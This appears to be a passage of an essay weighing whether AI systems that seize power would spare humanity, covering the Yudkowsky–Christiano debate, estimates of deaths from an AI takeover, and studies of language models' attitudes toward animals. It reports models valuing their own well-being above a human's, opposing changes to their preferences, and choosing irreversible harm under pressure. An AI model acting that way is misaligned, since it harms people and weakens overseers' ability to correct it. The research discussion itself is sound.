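Yudkowsky does offer a theory, which is that human kindness resulted from a series of accidents. Christiano summarized his list roughly as follows:

- Early humans needed to trade favors.
- They weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favors and kinship.
- Their neighbors were usually their allies, so it paid to be nice to whoever was nearby.
- They predicted other people by imagining themselves in their place.
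- Their cultures developed religion and a belief in moral truth, for reasons that might not have applied elsewhere.
- Evolution had little time to keep shaping them once they could reason well enough to do without these habits.

The supplement describes how some of these could have gone differently. Aliens that were good at arithmetic before they formed large groups might have evolved to recognize that one individual shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and to help each accordingly. They would never have needed a vaguer warmth that could extend to strangers. A species that lived among close relatives, as ants do, might have had no use for friendship with outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the movement against slavery drew heavily on the Christian belief that God made all people, and they aren't sure humanity would have reached universal concern without it.

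Christiano argued that a longer list of conditions behind human kindness makes kindness look more common. Nobody has shown that these conditions are unusually good at producing kindness, and nothing ensured that humans would get an unusual number of them. If ten random features of human life each made people a bit kinder, other species would probably have some random features that did the same. He also pointed out that totals tend to vary less from case to case when they combine many separate causes, much as the average of ten dice varies less than a single roll.

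His argument depends on the causes adding together. Suppose there are ten possible causes of kindness, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring in a given species. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, the chance that a species has some is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If kindness requires all ten, the chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore agree on every cause on the list and still disagree this much about how common kindness is.

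Human kindness probably involves both patterns. Caring for relatives and trading favors can each make an animal helpful without the other. But caring about powerless outsiders seems to have taken several further steps, and a species could stop at any of them. Christiano's assumption is therefore plausible for a trillionth of kindness, since any one cause might leave a preference that faint, but less plausible for anything as elaborate as the conservation ethic.

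An AI might also lack all of these causes at once. Kin, childhood and tribal life occur together because they are all features of social animals, so an AI that lacks one lacks the others, and we can't treat them as ten separate chances. Christiano replied that AI systems have causes of their own. Developers train them in situations where being kind to humans is useful, and people expect them at least to appear kind. (The systems also learn from text written by kind people.) He saw no reason to think that evolution's pressures would produce real kindness while these would produce only the appearance of it.

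Soares answers that the usefulness of being kind can produce many traits besides kindness. An agent that needs allies could build a reputation for honesty, let others inspect its thinking, or merge with its partners completely. Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' goals could differ from humans in how many it adopted, how long it stayed patient, and what it counted as cheating. Soares thinks humans settled these details in one particular way, and that a mind that settled them differently might not seem nice to us at all.

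That is a good argument against expecting the human version of kindness. It is less effective against Christiano's claim, which allows for much variety as long as some faint concern for what weaker agents want remains.

### Shaped before and after becoming clever

Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were less intelligent, and if it had kept shaping them at the same rate after they became clever, they might eventually have lost their kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable.

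A person who helps a stranger because it feels right can't easily work out whether the stranger will ever return the favor. For most of human history, acting on that feeling served people well enough. A smarter agent could calculate when helping would benefit it and withhold help the rest of the time. If training rewarded that benefit, it would gradually favor the calculation over the feeling.

Christiano thinks an AI would lose its kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. An AI that learns to prove theorems gains nothing from losing an interest in human welfare, because that interest never affects a proof. But Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if it trained for a long time on tasks where kindness lowers its reward, such as bargaining hard with people who plead with it. Much therefore depends on which tasks developers choose, and human history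 provides no evidence about that.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a more recent essay on the same question, the narrator expects artificial superintelligence to be callous unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. The essay opens with an imaginary optimist who complains that humans and language models are both evidence against this prediction. People who share the narrator's view can accept everything Christiano says about humans, because they deny that future systems will come from a similar enough process.

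### Drawing the target afterward

When people pick a trait because humans have it and then ask whether other minds will have it too, they may be acting like a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the hole and claims to be a good shot. Each species would find its own peculiarities natural. If we asked whether AIs will like music, for example, we would be asking only because we like it.

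Christiano thought this objection failed for kindness, because any species about to build something more powerful than itself would want to know whether its creation would be kind, even if the species wasn't kind itself. By contrast, a species would ask whether its creation would make art only if it made art itself.

A single example tells us more about how common kindness is than about how common life is. Anyone who asks how common life is must live on a planet that has it, so finding life at home tells them little about how often it arises. But a ruthless species could still ask how common kindness is. Humans could have been such a species, so the fact that they found some kindness in themselves is evidence of how often it arises.

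The conservation ethic is harder to generalize from the human case. Every species facing a successor would want to know whether it will survive and how its successor will treat it, but it is hard to believe that every species would ask whether its successor will want to keep *species* in existence. Humans have hunted, farmed, worshipped and raced animals, kept them as pets, exhibited them in zoos and protected them in nature reserves. Someone looking for reassurance can pick out the reserves, but if humans had none and were devoted to their pets, the same person could have made a similar argument from pets.

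Suppose there are 20 habits that would look reassuring, and a powerful species has an independent 5% chance of developing each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so we shouldn't be surprised that humans have one. If AI successors belong in the same class, they have only a 5% chance of developing the same habit as humans, but about a 64% chance of developing at least one of the 20. The sharpshooter objection is therefore strong against the claim that AI successors will be conservationists, but much weaker against the claim that they will have some protective habit. We don't know whether a different habit would protect humans as well as a reserve protects chimpanzees.

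Christiano's example is people's concern that actual cows get what they actually want, which he distinguishes from liking how cows look. He doesn't rely on conservation, so proving that the conservation ethic is an accident of Victorian history would do little to weaken his argument. For the same reason, his argument gives little support to Musk's example of chimpanzee reserves, which people set up without finding out what any particular chimpanzee would prefer.

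People have made expensive efforts to save endangered species but have done very little to satisfy the wishes of individual animals, including the billions on farms. Concern for individuals' wishes is the motive less vulnerable to the sharpshooter objection, yet the evidence for it is weaker where animals are involved. The evidence is stronger among humans, since people support disaster victims and refugees they will never meet, but they are helping members of their own species.

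### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different problem. He thought an AI at around human level might well share something like human kindness, but he expected the idea to stop making sense to the AI as it became more powerful and thought harder about it. "Respect the preferences of existing weak agents" depends on the concepts *existing*, *weak*, *agent* and *preference*, and a much better thinker might find them all confused. It could decide, for instance, that the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 were not special, and that true kindness meant making room for better ones.

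Habryka compared this to how people's attitudes to gods have changed. Someone in the ancient world might have been appalled to hear that future humans would set aside nothing for the gods of the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people who don't believe in these gods have stopped thinking in those terms, and they don't feel that they have become any harsher.

Christiano took this to be a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a long time. He doubted that people would stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing beings in order to optimize impartially, and said that most people would find the suggestion implausible. He saw replacing everyone alive with better beings as a conclusion that utilitarians reach and hardly anyone else accepts. Habryka answered that his point was more general. He thought that reflection would change such concepts chaotically, so that even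 two humans might end up with very different ideas of kindness.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also found Habryka's prediction implausible. He could imagine choosing to end spare copies of himself to free up resources, but only because he would endorse that choice. He expected that he and most other people would still want to keep alive anyone who wished to live.

Even if reflection removed 99% of a millionth, one part in a hundred million would remain, which is 10,000 times more than a trillionth. Habryka's argument therefore works only if kindness disappears almost completely. That could happen if an AI concluded that the idea was a mistake, as people did with the sky gods, but it is less likely if the AI only came to care about other things more.

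*niceness is unnatural* describes how a complete loss might happen. An AI might notice that it is nice to a person smiling at its camera but feels nothing for distant people. It could make its attitudes consistent by caring about the distant people too, or by ceasing to care about the person in front of it. Human moral progress has often gone the first way. Soares argues that consistency itself doesn't favor that direction. This is correct, but it is also no reason to expect the second.

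Neither side can test these predictions on humans, the only known case. Humans have long had power over other species and have shown them kindness, but they have never been able to rewrite their own motives.

### What sparing people would cost

Christiano's argument would be much less interesting if protecting humanity took a lot of resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written during the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates how much AIs that have seized power and want to expand as fast as possible would lose by keeping people alive. Their factories and power plants could make the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps by boiling the oceans, so the AIs would have to pause long enough to build shelters and move everyone in. The essay estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that keeping people alive would reduce the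 resources the AIs eventually reach by well under a billionth.

A rough calculation shows why a year's delay matters so little. Because the universe is expanding, the most distant galaxies a spacecraft could ever reach are now about 16 billion light-years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year for every year of delay. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the fraction lost is about 3 × 1/16,000,000,000, or one part in five billion. A month's delay would lose a twelfth of that. Preserving the Earth's environment instead of moving people into shelters would take longer, but *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the loss would still probably be less than a billionth. If people were kept only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains, the loss might be a trillionth.

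The usual reply is that an agent needs a reason to give something up, even when the amount is small. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. It would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he spent $77 on an expensive cookie, it would be almost entirely because he wanted the cookie.

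Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, those people wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, or roughly 1/200,000 of the power that would be lost through the gap in the collectors.

This refutes the view Yudkowsky was targeting, that superintelligences will leave humans alone simply because space is big. Christiano, however, thinks a faint motive to spare humans is fairly likely, and argues that it would be enough because sparing them would take few resources. Humanity would also be less of a stranger to its AI successors than a random member of the public is to Arnault. Christiano notes that a mind could come to care a little, positively or negatively, about the civilization that created it.

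A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes the idea that a faint motive to preserve the Earth would be enough because the AI would give up so little. Even if the AI gave up only one galaxy in a billion, it would still lose a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. The commenter points out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

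The two sides assume different kinds of preference. An AI might put a fixed value on human survival, as some people do on a species' existence. If sparing humanity meant a year's delay, and the AI would lose two galaxies as a result, it would do so only if it valued humanity more than two galaxies. Suppose instead that an AI has resources *R*, leaves *h* of them to humans, and tries to maximize (1 − *k*) ln(*R* − *h*) + *k* ln *h*. The best choice is then *h* = *kR*, so it gives humans a fixed share *k* however rich it becomes. If *k* is one billionth and the AI can reach ten billion galaxies, it leaves ten of them to humans.

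Christiano measures kindness as a share of resources, so his definition describes the second kind of agent. Humans often behave that way. Americans have given about 2% of national output to charity for decades, even as they became much richer. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter answers that this may be true of humans but poorly describes AI systems that learn by maximizing a reward. If the commenter is right, an AI could care about people slightly and still let them die, even if saving them took only a small fraction of its resources.

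In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might attend to human welfare after satisfying its other preferences, but the second might never do so, because the values it lacks could be the ones that matter to people. They also doubt that an AI would pick up a faint preference for every idea it came across. Humans seem to do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it is a quirk that comes from peer pressure and tribal life.

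Even an AI that was willing to give something up to spare people might have a stronger reason to kill them. Christiano thinks the most likely reason is conflict between AIs, in which a delay of a few days could make one side lose most of what it hoped to win, even though AIs as a whole would lose almost nothing. Weak AIs might also kill people because they couldn't otherwise be sure of keeping power. For these reasons he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, though he also argued that AIs were fairly likely to care slightly about people.

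*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar figures. It estimates about an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, it estimates that half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

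Much of the 85% comes from trade, since the AI might expect aliens, or distant civilizations whose choices it could only predict, to reward it for sparing people. In a later comment, the author became somewhat less optimistic overall and estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough *for their own reasons* to spend more than one part in ten billion on human survival. The argument from conservation can support only the 35% estimate, because protecting a species in return for payment is not evidence of kindness.

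## What current AI models show

Forecasts of how much AI successors will care about people are guesses about systems that nobody has built, but researchers can test the systems that exist. Some language models might have acquired the conservation ethic without its biological causes, such as caring for infants or having ancestors who feared snakes. These models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who love animals.

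### How a model could inherit the ethic

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. To predict how a conservationist's letter continues, it has to learn what conservationists think, and for the same reason it has to learn what whalers and fur traders think. Pretraining therefore enables the model to write like any of them, but doesn't settle which views it will express by default. Developers settle much of that in later training, when they show the model examples of good answers and reward answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. This can strengthen, weaken or replace the conservationist's view, whether or not developers intend it.

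Models from different companies seem to learn similar values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, thirty models that all approve of saving whales are closer to one independent case than to thirty.

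Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether training on documents alone can give a model concern for animals. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,500 AI-written documents that presented animal welfare as a normal part of good decision-making, without stating that the model ought to care about animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a version trained on pro-animal questions and answers scored 40%. But the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers, so their format may not explain the difference.

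In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. This suggests that an AI's concern for other species might extend to people, but the test had only 15 questions.

The effect did not last when Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both versions further on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the version trained on documents scored 48% and the other scored 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. They note that Tice and colleagues found more durable effects from similar documents, and suggest that the order of training may matter, because Tice and colleagues added the documents before teaching the model to answer questions.

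Later training can also change attitudes that nobody meant to change. Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to rate the extent to which animals have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.04, compared with 6.25 among 500 Americans. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity so that they asserted their own consciousness, the average rose to 7.54, while the rating for human minds hardly changed.

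This suggests that training a model to deny having a mind can make it attribute less of one to animals. But the same alteration raised the rating for technology from 1.88 to 6.82, while people rated it 1.86. The altered models seem to have attributed minds to almost everything, which doesn't show a better understanding of animals. An AI could also believe that animals have rich mental lives and still not care what happens to them.

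Some developers write down the values they want their models to have. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world, which is fairly close to the conservation ethic. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support "human and ecological flourishing". The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but their research proposal doesn't commit the companies to anything.

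### Greener than the average German

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, put 17 questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes to 31 models. Seven questions concern feelings, such as outrage about deforestation, and ten concern judgments, such as whether people should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both feelings and judgments, and four scored below it on both. Twenty-two of the 31 fell within one standard deviation of the average.

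The answers depended on the role assigned to a model and on who the user claimed to be. Kunkel and colleagues tested this on three models with six professional roles, including the finance director of a large corporation and an environmental campaigner. They plotted each model's feeling and judgment scores, both on a scale from 0 to 10, as a single point and measured how far it moved. If a model's feeling score falls by 1.5 and its judgment score by 1.2, the point moves √(1.5² + 1.2²), or about 1.9.

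| Model | Average shift when the model was assigned a role | Average shift when the user claimed the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These shifts are large, because the 31 models' ordinary scores all lay between about 6 and 10. The models may shift under assigned roles only because they follow instructions, just as an actor can play a ruthless finance director without becoming one. The shifts in response to the user are harder to explain this way, because someone with a settled concern for nature would not lose much of it on learning that the listener worked in finance.

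Most of the questions also concern human interests, such as health, quality of life and the world that future generations will inherit. A person could agree with nearly all of them and not mind the loss of a frog. Two others come closer to the conservation ethic by asking whether ecosystems have inherent value worth investing billions or trillions to preserve. Kunkel and colleagues are wary of reading much into answers about money, because they found that the amount a model would invest in ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was phrased in billions or trillions.

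*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) deals with extinction more directly, testing five models on 21,955 species from the main international list of species at risk. But it measures how reliable the models' information is, and a model could know which frogs are endangered without valuing them. To test for the conservation ethic, researchers could have a model choose between saving 500 animals of a common species and the last 500 of a rare one, then make the rare ones steadily more expensive to save. None of the studies discussed here did this.

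### One human or a hundred pigs

There is more evidence about how models value individual animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 1,003 statements reflecting speciesism (discrimination based on species) to 17 models. In a typical example, someone praises the softness of their new pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognized 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

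Many people wear leather, so 34% may not be low by human standards. The details look very much as if the models inherited Western culture's concern for animals along with the usual exceptions to it. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. In a separate test, four models usually refused to continue a sentence about killing or eating a cat, dog or dolphin, but most of them readily continued one about a pig, cow or chicken.

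Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. In one set, two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. The models nearly always saved a single human instead of dogs or pigs, even when the other boat held a hundred animals. American adults favored humans less strongly than the models did, and children less strongly still.

In another set, a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is enough medicine for only one. People favored the human in every version. When the two patients had equal mental ability, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee had greater ability, five models favored it and two were neutral. When the human had greater ability, six favored the human.

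Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. This could also explain the boat results, if the models rated a human's mental capacity far above a pig's and gave little weight to numbers.

If that is right, it is bad for people living alongside a more capable AI, because an AI that applied the rule consistently would save another AI before a human, and perhaps before a hundred humans. Mazeika and colleagues found a hint of something similar in OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, whose choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

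But a rule for emergencies doesn't determine how an agent behaves when it can help everyone. A doctor with one dose of medicine might give it to the younger of two patients, but would treat both if there were two doses. AI successors would have vast resources, so they might rarely have to choose between a person and an AI. The dilemmas also specified that the human and the chimpanzee could suffer equally, which might not be true of a human and an AI. Finally, the descriptions emphasized mental ability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues don't know whether the models would have given similar weight to an obviously irrelevant trait if that had been emphasized instead.

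### Coherent answers about what nature is worth

The models in those dilemmas are now several generations old. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports that newer models give more coherent answers about value. Alexander and Kling gave six models a stated-preference survey in which American households had voted on whether to pay a yearly tax for cleaner rivers and lakes, and asked each model to advise a household with a given income how to vote.

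Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest, became much less likely to recommend the program as the tax rose. They also generally valued larger improvements more, unlike the shoppers in Atlanta who offered about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. For example, Sonnet 5's votes implied a value of $1,220 a year for one program for the household's local waters, and $1,808 for a program that delivered the same benefits and more.

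Human respondents valued those programs at about $217 and $492. Across all the programs, Sonnet 5's figures averaged about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. The higher figures could reflect greater concern for nature or generosity with someone else's money, since the models were only advising. Alexander and Kling point out that passing these tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. The study also did not test whether models act in line with their advice.

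### Why words are weak evidence of conduct

A chatbot's stated values can differ from its conduct for several reasons. Training rewards answers that people like, and most people like to hear that nature matters. A direct question about animals also draws the model's attention to them, whereas during a task the model may attend only to its instructions. And a model can sound compassionate because it has learned the right vocabulary. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) tries to avoid this last problem by using pairs of answers that share most of their words but take opposite positions on animal welfare.

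A model might answer that breaking into a stranger's computer would be harmful, and still break into one if that were the fastest way to finish a task. Its answer would show that it could state the moral standard, but not that the standard governed its actions.

### Swerving for a pig

A better test requires the model to give something up to spare an animal. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a game in which each drove two tractors and tried to harvest as much corn as possible. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units. Each tractor started with more than 200 units, enough to collect the whole harvest without hitting any animals.

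In one version, the instructions said the team would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, but didn't define morality or mention animals. The other version left out morality. Six models that reason before answering produced usable results in both versions. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which they drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality in the instructions | No mention of morality |
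|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

The models could therefore predict that a decent driver would spare the pig, but most of them acted on this only when the instructions mentioned morality. Even then, small changes to the instructions could affect the results. Adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to the 39% in the table. A filler passage of the same length had no such effect, so the added length alone does not explain the rise.

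Elon Musk has argued that an AI would spare humans because it would gain so little by eliminating them. This only works if the AI places at least a little value on humans. An agent that places any value on an animal should go around it whenever the detour uses no extra fuel. About 22% of the detours in the game used no extra fuel, and some models still drove over animals when they could have taken one of these detours.

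All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If they had no preference, the chance of all nine leaning the same way would be 2 × (½)⁹, or about 0.4%. Every model drove over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. A conservationist would be more likely to favor the wild animals, although the game didn't describe any of the animals as rare.

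The test was only a game, and many people who would brake for a real pig would run one over on a screen. The instructions said to treat the shift as real, but the models often called it a game or a simulation in their reasoning. They may also have taken their orders literally, since the task was to deliver corn. These are good reasons not to conclude that the models would be ruthless with real animals, but they don't make the models' kind words better evidence of how they will act.

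### Booking a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. The customers asked for things like an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and never mentioned animal welfare. In each case the option that best fitted the request involved harming animals, but several others did not. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, picked a harmless option 64.7% of the time, about the same as the 65% expected from choosing at random, and the lowest two did so 19% of the time. These choices may not show whether a model cares about animals, since an employee who does might still sell tickets to a bullfight.

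The models scored below chance because they gave customers what they seemed to want, as a human agent might, which doesn't show that the models preferred cruelty. When the instructions described a travel company that favored experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the models chose harmless options 17 to 77 percentage points more often. They could act on some concern for animals, but by default they treated the choice as the customer's.

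The models' choices also varied with what people have criticized in public. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, the models did better on activities whose treatment of animals had attracted more attention in news, searches and Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.58). This is only suggestive with so few scenarios, but it fits the idea that models learn particular controversies more readily than a general principle. Such a model might protect pandas but overlook a snail that nobody has campaigned for.

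### Irreversible harm under pressure

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing how models treat extinction. Northen and Wang gave models practical decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another avoided that harm. They then raised the pressure in six steps, for instance by making one target the only measure of success, threatening to shut the model down, or telling it to ignore side effects.

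Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never chose the irreversible harm at the two mildest levels. At the next four levels, it chose that harm in 9%, 14%, 64% and 77% of cases. Northen and Wang average these rates, giving the first and last levels half weight: (0.09 + 0.14 + 0.64 + 0.77/2) ÷ 5, or about 0.25. Scores range from 0, for a model that never chooses the harm, to 1, for one that always does.

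Northen and Wang then tested 21 publicly available models. Two leading models scored 0, while the worst scored 0.93. They conclude that most of the models express concern but stop acting on it under pressure. The evidence for this is limited because ten models gave no usable rating of their own concern. Of the other eleven, six showed a clear gap between their words and their choices. AI wrote the scenarios, and Claude models, which were among the best performers, helped with the project. Northen and Wang acknowledge that this could have favored the Claude models.

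Still, it is significant that any models never gave in. An AI that refuses to do irreversible damage even under threat of shutdown does what the conservation ethic requires, whatever its reason. But the reason could affect its future behavior, since a model that has learned a rule about obvious environmental dilemmas might not apply it to a case that looks different.

Northen and Wang also trained the resistance into Qwen3-30B. They used a few hundred documents about outcomes that were good for people, nature and AI together, mixed with a larger amount of other text. The most successful version chose the irreversible harm in only one of 22 cases at the highest pressure. Instructions to talk about sustainability but put business first raised the untrained model's score from 0.25 to 0.97, but the trained model's only from 0.004 to 0.068. The trained model still went ahead in all 16 cases where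 that was right, such as controlling crop pests. Surprisingly, heavier training worked less well, and the most heavily trained version chose the harm in 32% of cases at the highest pressure.

These results give some support to Musk's version of the argument from conservation, in which developers choose what AI systems care about. They give less support to the hope that systems will pick up a robust ethic from human writing without anyone trying to instill it.

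### Whether inherited values would last

AI successors may be trained very differently from today's chatbots. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning that rewards results such as working code or a correct proof. Paul Christiano expects this to remove kindness only where kindness lowers the reward. But holding the conservation ethic means being willing to make some sacrifice, which lowers the reward.

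Suppose a system learning to drive tractors starts out swerving around 99% of the animals it meets, so the odds of swerving are 99 to 1. Swerving uses a little fuel, so each round of training multiplies those odds by 0.99. After about 457 rounds the system swerves around only half the animals, and after about 914 it hits 99% of them. If swerving used so little fuel that each round multiplied the odds by 0.999999, reaching half would take about 4.6 million rounds. Concern for animals might therefore survive ordinary training if acting on it used very few resources, but not if it used many, unless developers rewarded it.

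Expressing care for nature uses no fuel, so training of this kind would leave a system's survey answers largely unchanged while weakening the conduct those answers describe. The gap between what the system says and what it does could then grow, and surveys would be unlikely to reveal it.

Developers could prevent this by penalizing the harm, since a system that lost points for every animal it hit would soon learn to avoid them. When Brazilek and colleagues told two of the models in the tractor game that the treatment of animals counted toward the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. But developers can penalize only the harms they think of, and a penalty might teach the system to avoid losing points rather than to value animals.

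Training by other AI systems could further weaken the link to human writing. Companies already use AI to write some of their training text, and the choice of model affects the result. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents about animal welfare from the same template, models trained on the three sets scored 47%, 38% and 37% on the researchers' test. Small losses could also accumulate over many generations of models. If each generation passed on 90% of its concern for other species, about 35% would remain after ten generations (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% after fifty.

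Some AI systems may learn without human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so it could not inherit human habits of play. It still rediscovered some popular chess openings because they were good moves. A system that learned to run an economy in the same way might rediscover sustainable fishing because it is profitable, but it would have no comparable reason to value an inedible fish.

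An AI that already cared about other species might try to preserve that concern in its successors, just as people who love babies would refuse a pill that made them indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed. This opposition may alarm developers because it could make a bad value hard to correct. It would preserve a good value equally well, but only if the AI had that value by the time it was training its successors.

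## What such a motive would protect

Even if AI successors wanted to preserve the world they came into, as some humans do, Yudkowsky and Soares think people wouldn't fare well. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people preserve only the parts of nature that their other values favor. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Many would be glad to see malaria-carrying mosquitoes go extinct.

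Yudkowsky and Soares then discuss botflies, screwworms and other parasites whose larvae feed on living animals. They ask whether most people would leave these parasites exactly as they are if they had the technology to change them. People might at least engineer the larvae to numb their hosts, or make the insects lay their eggs in plants.

People may neglect earwigs only because they can't afford to save every species. But a civilization rich enough to save them all would probably still alter the parasites, because it would object to what they do. An AI with vast resources and a humanlike urge to preserve might likewise keep humans but change whatever conflicted with its other values. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those values to be strange, so they offer their examples of people without music or loneliness only as guesses.

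The frog is a weak example of neglect. Biologists described the first species in 1973, and nobody has seen it in the wild since 1981, so few people had a chance to care about it. It raised its young in its stomach, which interested Australian scientists enough that they later tried to clone the frog.

### Where the money goes

The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) summarizes a study, led by the ecologist Benoit Guénard, of nearly 15,000 conservation projects. Governments and charities spent $1.93 billion on these projects over 25 years, or about $77 million a year. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2%.

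Extinction risk explains little of this. Nearly a third of the money went to species that weren't threatened, while almost 94% of threatened species got nothing. More than a thousand species of lizard and snake are threatened, but seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles. According to Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, over 500 projects went to animals such as gray wolves and brown bears, which aren't in danger worldwide, though some local populations are. 41% of amphibian species are threatened, compared with 14% of bird species, according to *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation*. Yet Guénard's team found that funding for amphibians was low and falling.

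*Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* found a similar pattern in LIFE, the EU's main fund for nature projects. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Vertebrates | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Known species in Europe | about 1,800 | about 130,300 |
| Species with LIFE projects | 410 | 78 |
| Money | about €970 million | about €150 million |
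| Money per known species | €539,000 | €1,150 |
| Money per species with a project | €2.4 million | €1.9 million |

The average vertebrate species received 468 times as much funding as the average invertebrate species. Among species that had projects, the difference was only about 20%, so most of the bias was in which species got a project. If AI successors had a similar motive, how much they protected humans would depend largely on whether they picked humans at all.

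Looks are only one possible reason for the bias. Large animals are easier to count and need more land, and nobody has assessed most insects. Protecting a tiger's forest also protects the beetles in it. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, which covers only thoroughly assessed animal groups, found at least one conservation action on record for 58.7% of their threatened species. That is far more than the roughly 6% with funding in Guénard's study, probably because a reserve or a trade ban can cover species that no project names. Still, species close to extinction were less likely to have any action on record than near-threatened species. *Too threatened to try* describes the Java stingaree, a small, plain ray known to scientists since 1864. It received very little research attention before people drove it extinct.

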